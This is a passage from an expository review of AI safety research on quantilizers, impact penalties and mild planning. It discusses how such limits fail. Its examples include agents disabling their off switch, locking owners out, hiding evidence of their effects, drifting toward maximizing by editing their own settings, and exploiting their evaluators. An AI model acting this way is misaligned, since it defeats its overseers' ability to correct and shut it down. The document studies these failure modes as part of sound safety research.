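Every guarantee so far depends on the trusted distribution $D$. Demski and Garrabrant ask where such a distribution would come from, how anyone would estimate its average hidden cost, and how anyone would choose an acceptable level of risk.

The usual proposal is to weight actions by how likely a human is to perform them. MIRI's announcement suggested this so that the agent would behave like a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The designers then need a model that can generate such actions. A language model trained on human writing is an obvious candidate, because anyone can give it a task and ask it to continue as a capable, well-meaning person would.

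Quantilizing over such a model is easy when $q$ is not too small. Best-of-n sampling with 100 draws, which keeps the highest-scoring answer, makes no answer more than 100 times as likely as before, the same limit as quantilizing with $q = 1/100$. But a $q$ of one in a billion would take about a billion draws. Below some value of $q$, the designers would want the system to search for good actions instead, and a search that aims for the top of the ranking doesn't draw from it at random. The designers could train a second system to guess whether an action came from the base distribution or from the agent, and penalize the agent when the guess is right. This would replace a theorem about all possible costs with a guarantee that covers only the differences the second system has learned to notice.

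A learned model may also differ from the people it imitates in the rare cases that matter. A language model asked for the work of a brilliant biologist could answer as a real biologist would, or as a person with bad intentions would. It could also imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist, since its training text contains stories about such AIs. Selecting the highest-scoring of a million attempts makes each of these kinds of answer up to a million times as likely. That is tolerable if the model gives the dangerous kinds a probability of one in a billion, but not if it gives them one in ten thousand.

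A quantilizer's safety depends just as much on how often ordinary plans succeed. Suppose a fraction $s$ of ordinary plans complete the task and a fraction $d$ are disasters that score at least as well. To succeed reliably, the designers must set $q$ to about $s$, and the chance of disaster can then be as high as $d/s$. With one success in 100 plans and one disaster in 100,000, the chance of disaster is at most 0.1%. If the task is so hard that only one ordinary plan in a billion succeeds, the same protection requires that at most one in a trillion be a disaster. Drawing more plans doesn't help, because the bound depends on the ratio of disasters to successes among ordinary plans.

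MIRI conceded that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when the actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If nearly all the actions are useless, $q$ has to be tiny. If nearly all are excellent, the top 1% are barely better than the rest, and a 1% quantilizer accepts up to 100 times the hidden harm for almost no gain.

Designers can improve the ratio somewhat by arranging the task so that safe, successful plans are common. For example, an agent meant to make one paperclip could work in a room with wire, tools and a robot arm, and its score could give no credit for a second paperclip. A person could make a paperclip there, so many ordinary plans would succeed, and $q$ could be fairly large. This works only for tasks whose safe solution people can already picture.

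Another suggestion is to choose at random among all plans that score within, say, 1% of the highest score, instead of among the top 1% of plans. This avoids choosing mediocre plans when many of them are in the top 1%. But if only disasters get the highest scores, every plan within 1% of them may be a disaster too, and the agent loses the protection of the $1/q$ bound. Taylor's own refinement was "targeted-impact" quantilization, which MIRI described as keeping the agent's impact low in one restricted domain without requiring a low impact overall. This might capture more of the benefits of maximizing.

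### The claim that a quantilizer is an optimizer with a short output

According to a 2021 argument on LessWrong, a quantilizer performs as well as a perfect optimizer that can give only a short answer, and is therefore no safer than such an optimizer. MIRI researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and were generally dissatisfied with the idea.

The argument compares a quantilizer with $q = 2^{-n}$ to an optimizer that may output at most $n$ bits. For $n = 20$, these are a one-in-a-million quantilizer and an optimizer whose answer is at most 20 zeros and ones long. Both can specify a strategy by writing a program that carries it out.

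The optimizer's best answer is one of only about two million answers of 20 bits or fewer. If the base distribution chooses programs at random and favors short ones, that answer has a probability of about one in a few million. A quantilizer with $q$ slightly below that probability must choose this answer or one that scores at least as well.

In the other direction, suppose a fixed pseudo-random generator draws a long list of strategies from the base distribution. About one in a million of them is in the top millionth, so the first such strategy probably appears within the first few million entries. Writing down its position takes a little over 20 bits. The optimizer can therefore match the quantilizer by outputting that number with a short instruction to generate the list and carry out that entry. So the two perform about equally well, up to a small fixed number of extra bits.

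This is a sound argument about scores, but the conclusion about safety depends on the base distribution. The argument about scores needs a distribution over short programs. Suppose a program that launches a dangerous maximizer can be described in 30 bits. Under a distribution over random programs, that program has probability around $2^{-30}$, and a quantilizer with $q = 2^{-30}$ would be about as likely to launch the maximizer as the short-output optimizer. Suppose instead that $D$ describes what a careful engineer types during a working day, and that the engineer would type the program with probability $2^{-200}$. A quantilizer with the same $q$ then chooses it with probability at most $2^{-170}$. This quantilizer may also perform much worse than the optimizer, because the optimizer's best strategy may be something people never do.

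The second half shows only that the short-output optimizer can match the quantilizer's score, not that it would choose the same plan. If another answer of the same length scores higher, the optimizer takes it, however strange it is. The equivalence is therefore an argument against quantilizing over a distribution with no connection to human behavior. It is also a reason to be wary of small settings, since 20 bits is enough to pick out one plan in a million, and a few dozen bits can describe a great deal if the agent can run programs on a computer.

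### Many choices in a row

A bound on the risk of one choice does little to protect an agent that makes many. Suppose that the agent with 10,000 plans faces 50 such choices, each independent of the others. A 1% quantilizer has a 10% chance of disaster each time, so its chance of at least one disaster is $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or about 99.5%. The chance is about 39% for a 10% quantilizer and about 5% for an imitator. The bound still holds, because the expected number of disasters is 5 for the 1% quantilizer and 0.05 for the imitator, a 100-fold difference, but even one disaster may be irrecoverable.

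The designers could instead apply the rule once to the whole series of 50 choices. Then no complete series becomes more than 100 times as likely as under the base distribution. This limits the risk of any harm, including one that builds up over several steps, but the agent gains far less. If the scores are normally distributed, a 1% quantilizer that chooses separately each time gains about 2.7 standard deviations per choice, or 133 over the 50. One that selects a whole series from the top 1% gains about 19 in total, a seventh as much. A 100-fold limit on the series allows an average increase in likelihood of only about 10% per choice, so the agent comes close to imitating the base distribution.

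Choosing each action separately is safe only if the total hidden harm is the sum of the harms from each choice, which may not be true. Suppose a disaster takes ten steps in order, such as opening an account, renting a server and copying some code to it, and each step makes up 1% of what people ordinarily do at that point. The base distribution gives the whole sequence a probability of one in $10^{20}$. If each step is also the best-scoring 1% of the available actions, a 1% quantilizer takes all ten with certainty.

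Taylor analyzed repeated games in which both scores and costs add up across independent rounds. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in this area, extended the idea in 2018 to Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between states and earns rewards over time. The hidden cost in her version is an unknown penalty on each state. The designers know only that a reference policy $\sigma$, such as a human's usual behavior, has a limited average penalty. The agent then picks the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

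$$E_{Z_\pi}[R] - \eta \,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}$$

where $R$ is the reward in each state, $Z_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that the policy spends in state $s$ (with earlier time counting for more), and $\eta$ sets how much hidden penalty matters. If a person spends 1% of the day in the storeroom and a policy would spend 20% of it there, the ratio is 20. With $\eta$ at 0.01, that costs the policy 0.2 in reward. The policy has to avoid visiting any one state far more often than the person does, so an action's share of the day counts, and not only how unusual it was at one moment.

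Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, the best policy here sometimes has to choose at random. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, showed that a computer can still find it exactly in polynomial time, meaning the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. So quantilizing over time is not fundamentally harder to compute than ordinary planning. The result assumes a finite list of states and complete knowledge of how actions lead from one to another, which no agent in the real world has. Kosoy left for later work the case where the agent must learn the effects of its actions. The penalty is also assigned to states, so a harm that comes only from doing ten ordinary things in a row is not penalized unless the description of each state records what happened before.

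*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues, describes an agent that avoids repeated exposure in a simpler way. In some states, called corrupt, the reward the agent observes is wrong. The agent wanders at random until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays there, so it risks choosing a corrupt state only once. Everitt and colleagues proved that its average loss comes close to zero when only a small share of the states are corrupt. The method suits a world where the agent can visit every state without harm and remain in any of them, but few jobs are like that.

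### Would a quantilizer remain a quantilizer?

Yudkowsky thought that a quantilizer would be less prone than a satisficer to become a maximizer. MIRI's announcement explains that building a maximizer is an excellent way to satisfice, but not necessarily an effective way to quantilize. If the base distribution gives a very low probability to handing decisions to a maximizer, the quantilizer will rarely do it, however well it would score. For example, if one in a billion plans drawn from the base distribution builds a maximizer, a 1% quantilizer will choose such a plan at most one time in ten million.

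This assumes that building a maximizer is rare in $D$. It would be if $D$ described the plans of house painters, but software engineers routinely launch optimizing programs. If 1% of their ordinary plans do this and those plans score best, a 1% quantilizer will always choose one of them. The claim also covers only a single decision.

Demski and Garrabrant were more pessimistic. They wrote that a quantilizing agent "has no special reason to preserve the quantilization algorithm" when it improves itself or builds new agents. Their concern is that the score measures results on the task, so a successor gets no credit for being a quantilizer. Among the ordinary ways an agent could revise its own program, those that make it optimize a little harder will tend to score near the top.

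These two claims are compatible because a sudden jump to a maximizer may be very unlikely while a gradual drift toward one is likely. Suppose the agent's $q$ is stored in a configuration file, and at least 1% of ordinary maintenance plans cut it in half. If halving $q$ produces better results, a 1% quantilizer might always choose a plan that does so, and later versions might do the same as long as such plans remain common enough to fill their smaller top fraction. After ten such edits, $q$ has fallen from 1% to about 0.001%. The agent's rule allowed each edit, yet the last version can make a disaster a thousand times as likely as the first one could.

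The designers might remove from $D$ every action that changes the agent's own settings. A quantilizer never takes an action with zero base probability, so this particular drift would stop. But they would have to recognize every action with that effect, including a polite email asking a colleague to change the file, which would be hard to pick out among the many ordinary emails in $D$.

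## Limiting effort compared with limiting change in the world

An agent needs almost no effort to send an email that persuades a colleague to edit its settings, yet the consequences may be large. Some researchers therefore want to limit consequences directly. They use an impact measure, a number for how much an agent changes the world, which designers subtract from the agent's score. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe the aim of limiting impact as the "do nothing else" part of a request and call it hard to formalize.

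### Comparing worlds with and without the agent

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the agent the score

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ measures success at the task, $R$ is the impact and $\mu$ is the price of impact. They put an upper limit on $u$, so that the agent cannot justify a huge impact by pointing to a huge gain. $R$ has no upper limit.

To calculate $R$, the agent needs a world to compare with, and Armstrong and Levinstein chose one in which the AI is never turned on. To make that world a real possibility, they imagined sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The agent predicts the future given that the signal arrived ($X$) and given that it didn't ($\neg X$), and $R$ measures how much the two predictions differ.

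Any action moves some atoms, so the comparison has to ignore most differences. In one version the agent looks only at a very long list of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Writing $V_w$ for the values that these facts take in a world $w$, the penalty is

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

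Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that with millions or billions of such facts, a powerful AI could not take over the world without changing some of them.

Taken literally, this formula can give a tiny penalty to a very large change. Suppose the list has 20 facts, and without the AI each is independently and equally likely to take any of ten values. Every combination then has a probability of one in 10²⁰. If the AI moved every fact to one of ten new values, again independently and with equal probability, its measured impact would be only 10⁻²⁰. The formula gives a large penalty only when the AI makes some particular combination much more or less likely, and a longer list makes this problem worse. Comparing the facts one at a time would fix it, and Armstrong and Levinstein suggested that softer versions of the formula might work, but a strong optimizer would look for flaws of this kind.

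Another proposal defines low impact as being undetectable. If no record survives of some nineteenth-century Londoner, that person probably had very little impact. Similarly, an AI has a low impact if a well-informed observer 50 years later would need a great deal of evidence to work out whether anyone had turned it on. KL divergence does not work for comparing the world where the AI is on with the world where it is off, because "the AI is on" has probability 0 in the second world, which makes the divergence infinite.

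Setting $\mu$ is another problem. Designers could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a million small reductions might change nothing, and the next might take the AI from doing nothing to behaving dangerously. There may even be no useful value in between, since news that the AI has done anything at all could affect economic policy or the development of other AIs.

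### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by what the agent could still achieve afterwards. Their reasoning is that breaking expensive factory equipment gets in the way of many goals at once, probably including whichever goal the designers should have specified. The agent therefore gets a set of auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue, and pays for changing its ability to achieve them:

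$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal $i$ if it took that action and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

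Suppose the painting robot has three auxiliary goals: a clean garage, a blue car and a sorted toolbox. If it does nothing for a moment, it could still collect 10 on each, or 30 in total. Painting the car pink lowers the figure for the blue car to 8 and for the clean garage to 9. The total change is 3, so the penalty is 3/30 of λ, or 0.1λ. If the robot locks its owner out, nobody can switch it off, and all three figures rise to 14. The total change is then 12, and the penalty is 0.4λ. With λ at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used, the penalty for the lockout is about 0.27, far more than the robot would gain from a slightly better chance of success.

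The formula counts increases as well as decreases for this reason. If only losses counted, the lockout would be free.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five tiny grid worlds, with auxiliary goals generated at random. The full version, which planned ahead with a perfect model of each world, passed all five tests. It left a crate where someone could still move it, avoided a pedestrian and did not disable its off switch. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect in the crate test. An otherwise identical agent that counted only decreases in its ability to achieve the auxiliary goals disabled its off switch.

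Changing the baseline caused stranger failures. In one world the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. An agent penalized for differences from a world in which it had never acted rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break, because an intact vase counted as a lasting difference. An agent penalized for differences from the starting state interfered with a pallet that was already moving, because the movement counted as change. Turner and colleagues prefer a baseline that compares acting with not acting at each step, which avoids both failures.

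These results are encouraging for small worlds where the planner knows every rule, but they don't show that random auxiliary goals would cover what people care about in a city.

### Four ways to paint a car

A limit on effort and a limit on impact constrain different things, so an agent can have either without the other.

| | Optimizes hard | Optimizes mildly |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on impact | Paints the car, then spares, then guards them all | May start a process that paints every car it can reach |
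| Limit on impact | Paints the car, then works to keep anyone from noticing | Paints the car, cleans up and stops |

With neither limit, the robot is the familiar maximizer. If it is mild but has no limit on impact, it might think for one minute and accept the first plan with a 95% chance of success. Suppose that plan is a twenty-line program that tells an automated workshop to paint every car it can find pink and then build more workshops. The program takes a few seconds to write and has no stopping condition, because adding one would take another line. The workshops eventually turn the galaxies pink, although the robot made very little effort. They don't need to search for plans either, so even a rule that counted delegated optimization might miss them.

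A robot with only the impact limit has the opposite problem. The neighbors talk about a pink car and the owner posts a photo of it, and both are changes to the world. If the robot has reduced its penalty to 0.013, it will look for a way to reach 0.012. It might hide the car under a cover or delete the photo. Taylor and colleagues described such an agent, which uses all its resources to discreetly keep bystanders from noticing it. The undetectability definition would directly reward this behavior.

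With both limits, the robot paints the car, accepts that the neighbors will talk, and stops.

### The house that nobody may live in

Deleting the photo really can leave the world more like one without the robot, so the robot's hiding may not be the result of bad measurement. Taylor and colleagues gave a clearer example in response to an earlier version of Armstrong and Levinstein's paper. An agent has to build someone a house while keeping its impact low. If the owner lives in the house, the effects on their career and the local economy over the following years all count as impact. The agent may therefore get a better score by building the house and keeping the owner out.

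Suppose the finished house is worth 1, its presence on the plot counts as 0.1 of impact, and the owner living in it counts as another 0.5.

| Plan | Impact | Score at μ = 0.5 | Score at μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build the house and hand over the keys | 0.6 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Build the house and keep the owner out | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Increasing the penalty on impact makes the problem worse. At μ = 2, handing over the keys scores lower than doing nothing, and the lockout still scores highest.

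Taylor and colleagues suggested using cause and effect to separate the two kinds of impact. The agent would not be penalized for effects that follow from achieving the goal, such as the owner having somewhere to live, but would be penalized for others, such as stripping a neighbor's house for materials. They admitted that the division is imperfect. It would excuse the house later collapsing because of a bad design, since that follows from achieving the goal, and it would penalize spending money on materials, which is fine but doesn't follow from the goal. They also wanted the agent to ask its operator about doubtful effects.

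### Whether each limit covers for the other

Yudkowsky wanted agents to have both limits, because a mild agent would put less strain on an impact measure with a hidden flaw. In the house example, suppose one ordinary builder in 10,000 finishes the house and keeps the owner out. An agent that maximizes the penalized score keeps the owner out every time. A 1% quantilizer that ranks builders' plans by the same flawed score does so at most one time in 100, by the $1/q$ bound. Mildness therefore helps here even if nobody has noticed the flaw.

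Other kinds of mildness help less. At μ = 0.5, a satisficer with a threshold of 0.6 may choose either way of finishing the house. With a threshold of 0.8, the lockout is the only plan in the table that passes.

An impact limit can also guard against the failures of an effort limit, but only if the agent foresees the effects of its plans. The self-copying workshops would disturb almost every fact on Armstrong and Levinstein's list, and almost every auxiliary goal, so either measure should rule them out. But the agent calculates its impact from its own predictions. A robot that may think for only one minute might not work out what the workshops will be doing next year, so it would underestimate their impact and the plan would pass. A limit on computation can therefore weaken an impact limit, unless the designers exempt the time the agent spends predicting side effects.

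Delayed effects cause trouble even without a time limit. In Turner and colleagues' off-switch test, the agent could disable the switch one step before shutdown would have become unavoidable. Comparing that action with a single step of inaction gives a penalty of 1, because after that step the agent could still disable the switch. Comparing it with being shut down would give a penalty of 250 at the settings they used. An agent using the simplest version of the method, which planned only one step ahead, disabled the switch. Planning several steps ahead solved the problem in a world that lasted 20 steps, but a plan whose effects arrive after the agent's planning horizon would again avoid the penalty.

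Yudkowsky's full recommendation has a third part, a small task that the agent can easily complete. Each part guards against a failure that the others allow. An agent with a small task may still go to extremes to be certain of success, a low-impact agent may go to extremes to leave no trace, and a mild agent may happen to pick an easy plan with enormous effects. An agent with all three would have little reason to do anything except paint the car. This argument rests on examples, so there may be failures that all three parts miss.

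Combining mild optimization with an impact limit helps more when the two fail on different plans. If each lets through one bad plan in 100 and their failures are unrelated, only one in 10,000 gets past both. If the same plans get past both, the second limit adds almost nothing.

### Weaknesses the two limits share

Both limits need a baseline for what is normal. For a quantilizer it is the base distribution, and for an impact measure it is the world without the agent's action. Either baseline can include what the designers want to exclude. For example, a base distribution modeled on software engineers would include launching optimizers. Armstrong and Levinstein noticed a corresponding problem with their own baseline, which is that if the start signal failed, people would probably just try again. The baseline world would then contain the AI a little later, and an impact that matched what that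 AI would have done could count as zero. They thought designers could prevent the agent from taking later attempts into account.

The other problem the two limits share is that they discourage rare good outcomes. Curing a disease changes the world enormously, and hardly any ordinary plan achieves it, so both limits push the agent away from a cure for the same reason they push it away from a disaster.

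Armstrong and Levinstein looked for exceptions that would let a low-impact AI be useful. In one, the AI recommends a stock, and a year later its owners announce whether the advice was good. The AI must have a low impact compared with a world in which the announcement was equally favorable but the advice was chosen at random. With 1,000 stocks to choose from, that world has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The AI can make a lucky outcome likely, but the method is safe only if that outcome was reasonably possible without the AI. A quantilizer has a very similar limit, since it can do no better than the best action in its base distribution.

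In their other exception, an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. A single low-impact AI would refuse to help, so the designers build two, Alice and Bob, and each cares only about worlds in which the other is switched off. Alice supplies the laser's horizontal coordinate. In the worlds she cares about, the laser misses because it has no vertical coordinate, so her answer has a low impact. Bob supplies the vertical coordinate by the same reasoning, and together they deflect the asteroid. The method fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can walk around and see each other working.

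Armstrong and Levinstein worried that a series of low-impact AIs might together have a large impact, as Alice and Bob do on purpose. The same difficulty arises with many mild AIs. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed making each AI indifferent to the others, but called this a patch rather than a principled solution.

### Designs and experiments that involve both

Aspiration-based agents could combine limits on effort and on change in the world by using impact to help choose among the policies that hit their target. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), the agent never adds its task and safety criteria into one number, so a gain on the task can't make up for a loss of safety. But if the agent always chose the option with the lowest impact, it would again be optimizing hard, and might take extreme steps to keep its impact low.

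*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) combines a bounded task with low impact. The agent's score has five parts, weighted so that a lower-ranked part can't outweigh a higher one. From highest to lowest, the parts are deferring to a person, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. The impact term extends Turner and colleagues' measure to an agent that can't observe everything. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game the best policy asks for approval, leaves the off switch alone and brings its measured impact to exactly zero.

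The agent is still a maximizer, and zero is a demanding target. If one auxiliary goal concerned the car's color, painting it would count as a violation. The honesty and deference terms might prevent most attempts at hiding, but only if designers can specify them well. The paper's abstract claims bounded risk when a system learns each part with a small mean-squared error, but the theorem makes the stronger assumption that the learned score is nearly right in every possible history. The difference matters because a maximizer would find the few large errors that a small average error allows.

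*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts Turner and colleagues' impact penalty so that its weight rises after a harmful action and falls after a harmless one, until the rate of harm settles near a chosen target. This works better for small, repeated mistakes than for a first mistake that nobody can undo.

Tests on language models are fairly new. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), research on unrequested changes by language-model agents has mostly evaluated finished models. The paper instead trains agents on examples of what not to do. None of its variants learned to ask for clarification when it was unclear which contact the user meant.

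Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) make the most direct comparison in *Correlated Proxies*. They penalized some agents for taking different actions than an ordinary policy would, and others for ending up in different situations. The first penalty resembles mild optimization that keeps an agent near a base distribution. The second is closer to an impact limit, though it compares the agent with ordinary behavior instead of with doing nothing.

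In one simulation, an agent giving insulin to a diabetic patient was trained on a flawed score that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step changes each action only a little, but it can leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The ordinary policy had a true score of −72.6 (in thousands, where higher is better), and an agent trained with no penalty fell to −599. Penalizing departures from the ordinary policy's actions gave a score between −75 and −73, no better than the ordinary policy itself. Penalizing departures from its combinations of situation and action gave about −48, close to the −43.4 of an agent trained on the true score.

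The advantage was much smaller in a traffic simulation, where the ordinary policy scored −2.28, the first penalty gave about −1.3 and the second about −1.2. So keeping each step ordinary is sometimes enough, but the insulin case shows how it can fail when small departures accumulate. Laidlaw and colleagues reported results for the best penalty weight in each case, which they needed the true score to identify. Designers outside a simulation would not have that score.

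## Keeping internal reasoning and search mild

A quantilizer limits which action an agent takes, and an impact penalty limits what the action may change. Neither limits how the agent comes up with its options. Before a painting robot moves, it works out what the owner wants, drafts plans, predicts their results and perhaps writes some code. Yudkowsky points out that in ordinary reasoning, taking the best option is often just as easy as taking a random good one. The same applies to the robot's choices at each step, and in a program the difference may be a single line.

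### One planning episode

Suppose the owner asks for a pink car by Friday. The robot can maximize at any of these steps.

| Step | Mild way | Maximizing way | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the request | Take the usual meaning | Pick the reading that is easiest to satisfy | A toy car counts |
| Predict results | Use the most plausible forecast | Use the forecast that favors the plan most | The plan needs paint that dries in a minute |
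| Draft plans | Think of three familiar ones | Generate a million and keep the top ten | Many of the ten are scoring mistakes |
| Split the plan into subtasks | Buy paint at the usual shop | Find the cheapest paint anywhere | The paint is stolen |
| Write code and use tools | Order one tin | Launch an optimizer to place the orders | A second search starts with no limit |
| Decide whether to keep thinking | Stop at an adequate plan | Continue while any improvement is possible | The search never ends |

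Randomizing the final choice doesn't undo the optimization in earlier steps. Suppose a robot picks at random from ten plans, each the best of 100,000 drafts. If the drafts' scores follow a normal distribution, the chosen plan will score, on average, about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean draft. A true 10% quantilizer, which picks at random from the top 10% of drafts, would average about 1.8 above. The robot's search can also make a rare plan up to 100,000 times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single random draft.

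### Plans that fool the agent's own evaluator

The drafting step is dangerous because the agent's evaluator, which estimates how good a plan is, makes mistakes. The more plans the agent compares, the more likely it is to choose one that the evaluator has badly overrated. This is the optimizer's curse applied to the agent's own judgment. Suppose the evaluator overrates one plan in a million so badly that any such plan ranks first. An agent that compares three plans has a 0.0003% chance of including one. If it compares a million, the chance is 63%, and with ten million it is almost certain. A 20-step plan with ten options at each step has 10²⁰ versions, so even an evaluator that fails on only one plan in a trillion fails on 100 million of them.

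Alex Turner, who also co-wrote *Conservative Agency*, and Garrett Baker argued in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022) that designers should avoid this situation altogether. They criticized two common designs, one in which an actor proposes plans to get high marks from a grader and another in which the agent picks the highest-scoring of all possible plans. Both designs give the agent a reason to look for the grader's mistakes.

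His illustration is a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard or about choosing plans that she would rate as hard work. Both versions of the boy behave well at first. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and the boy who cares about ratings discovers that she would rate plans involving the teacher slightly higher, so he puts a little less effort into his work. A far more intelligent version would look for whatever argument or odd string of symbols made his model of his mother give the highest possible rating.

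Turner did not think a simpler goal would help much. A grader for planting flowers has the same weakness if a powerful search can choose among all plans. Making the grader smarter as the actor improves would not be enough either, because the actor would also get better at working out how the grader judges. He preferred agents that care about the result itself and generate a few sensible plans, and he estimated that he himself usually considers at most three.

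In the discussion under the essay, one commenter said that planning may be an effective part of intelligence and that trained agents might learn it even if nobody builds it in, so someone would have to work out how to get its benefits safely. Turner answered that he objected only to making an agent pursue high ratings, not to planning. Another commenter thought that an agent that didn't search for the best plan would lose in economic competition to one that did. Turner thought the reverse, because an exhaustive search has to spend effort protecting its evaluator from the search itself.

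A harder objection was that even a small search can turn up dangerous ideas. People consider few plans, yet they fall for scams and invent destructive ideologies. An AI as competent as a whole society might have to search as much as the society does, and it would then come across dangerous ideas about as often. Turner accepted that such ideas might be more common than he had assumed, but he maintained that a reflective agent would avoid plans that fool it, whereas an agent pursuing ratings would seek them out.

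This distinction is real, but it covers only errors that the agent would recognize. If a robot's idea of a pink car includes plastic toys, filling the driveway with toys is a success by the robot's own standards, so it has no reason to avoid that plan. Turner's argument is stronger as a criticism of exhaustive search with a fixed evaluator than as a reason to expect that an agent with learned values would be safe.

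A third commenter said that real planners face too much uncertainty to take a strict maximum and use something closer to softmax, the exponential reweighting in the video game table. The reply was that softmax changes little when one option looks far better than the rest. At β = 1, with a gap of 10 points between two equally common options, softmax picks the lower-scoring one about once in 22,000 choices.

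The risk that an agent exploits its evaluator also depends on how the agent uses it. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a helper model is more likely to be exploited when the main system is optimized against its signal, and less likely when the main system's goal is largely independent of it. An evaluator that checks three plans from another source is therefore much less likely to be exploited than one that guides the search.

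### Letting the evaluator's reliability set the limit

Turner considered quantilizing over plans as a remedy, but he asked where the base distribution and the cutoff would come from. Jeremy Gillen proposed an answer in "Soft optimization makes the value target bigger" (LessWrong, 2 January 2023), which keeps the usual base distribution, a model of what people do, but makes the cutoff depend on how reliable the agent's idea of its goal is.

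In Gillen's scheme, the agent has a probability distribution over utility functions instead of a single one. Designers test this distribution on ordinary cases that people have labeled, which gives them a generalization bound, a limit on its average error in such cases. The agent then chooses the distribution over policies that does best under the worst utility function compatible with the bound. In a toy example with 40 policies, the result was often exactly a quantilizer, and $q$ fell from 0.63 to 0.02 as the information about the goal improved. Where the estimates for the top policies were too noisy, the best distribution also avoided those policies.

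This approach is attractive because an agent optimizes harder only when its designers have evidence that its goal is accurate. But that evidence can be crude. Gillen cited a classifier of handwritten digits whose true error rate was about 1.8%, while the theoretical bound on it was about 16%. If designers followed Taylor's rule for expected shortfalls and set $q$ in proportion to such a bound, $q$ would be about nine times larger than necessary. Gillen also conceded that a bound from ordinary cases helps little with situations that never occur in them, and that strong optimization would need very high certainty about values. Designers in a hurry would be tempted to bypass the limit.

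Gillen and four others then studied the idea at AI Safety Camp, an online research program. Their *AISC team report* of June 2023 found that an agent with a perfect Bayes estimate of the true value doesn't need to be mild, but an agent with wrong beliefs is again maximizing a proxy. Giving the agent beliefs about the quality of its beliefs doesn't solve the problem, because those beliefs can also be wrong.

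In one of the team's examples, the errors cluster around −1, 0 and 1. The expected true value then rises and falls several times as the score increases. Because it can start falling well below the highest scores, discarding only the top few plans would not solve the problem. The team was still working on tests of soft optimization when it published, so the report supports the reasoning behind mildness but does not measure how well any mild planner works.

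### Five mild steps in a row

Limits applied action by action multiply over a series, and so do limits applied at each step of planning. If step $i$ uses a quantilizer with fraction $q_i$, a whole course of action can become up to

$$\frac{1}{q_1} \times \frac{1}{q_2} \times \cdots \times \frac{1}{q_n}$$

times as likely as under the base distribution. Suppose the robot uses 10% for its interpretation, its forecast, its plan, its subtasks and its code. Each step allows a tenfold increase, so the five together allow a 100,000-fold increase. Something that ordinary behavior produces once in a million tries could happen one time in ten. A designer who saw "10%" on every component might reasonably expect a tenfold limit.

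The worst case requires the same course of action to stay near the top at every step, which won't always happen. It is more likely when one flaw affects every step, such as an evaluator that always overrates plans in which humans never interrupt. Applying the tenfold limit to all five steps combined gives up most of the gain, as it does for a long series of actions. Each step could then choose only from the top 63%, which gains about 0.6 standard deviations instead of 1.8.

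Gillen's post describes a better method, which is to set the limit for the whole plan and then work out what it implies for each step. Suppose a plan has two steps, and people independently choose a clever option 10% of the time at each. Plans with two clever steps score best, followed by plans with one. Using a separate 10% quantilizer for each step would produce two clever steps every time, although people choose two only 1% of the time, a 100-fold increase. A 10% quantilizer over whole plans would choose two clever steps 10% of the time and exactly one 90% of the time.

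An agent can reproduce this one step at a time. It is clever at the first step 55% of the time. If it was clever, it is clever again 18% of the time; otherwise, it is always clever at the second step. The tenfold limit holds, but only if the agent knows at the first step what options it will have at the second and how they will score. Real planners have only estimates of this.

Chance causes another problem. Benjamin Kolb, a member of the 2023 team, raised it in *Scalable Soft Optimization*, his project proposal for the 2025 AI Safety Camp. He proposed to quantilize over trajectories, meaning whole sequences of actions and their results, by sampling from those whose total reward passes a threshold. But a trajectory's reward can depend partly on luck. Suppose that half the time people take a steady job that pays 5, and the other half they take a gamble that has a 10% chance of paying 10 and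 otherwise pays nothing. With a threshold of 8, only the gambles that paid off pass. An agent that copies the choices in those trajectories will always gamble, but it will still win only 10% of the time, so it will earn 1 on average instead of 5.

Kolb noted that soft Q-learning, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, has an adjustment that prevents this kind of risk-seeking. He thought a quantilizing version would inherit the adjustment but should ideally go beyond it. His document proposes experiments but reports no results.

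### Optimizers that training produces

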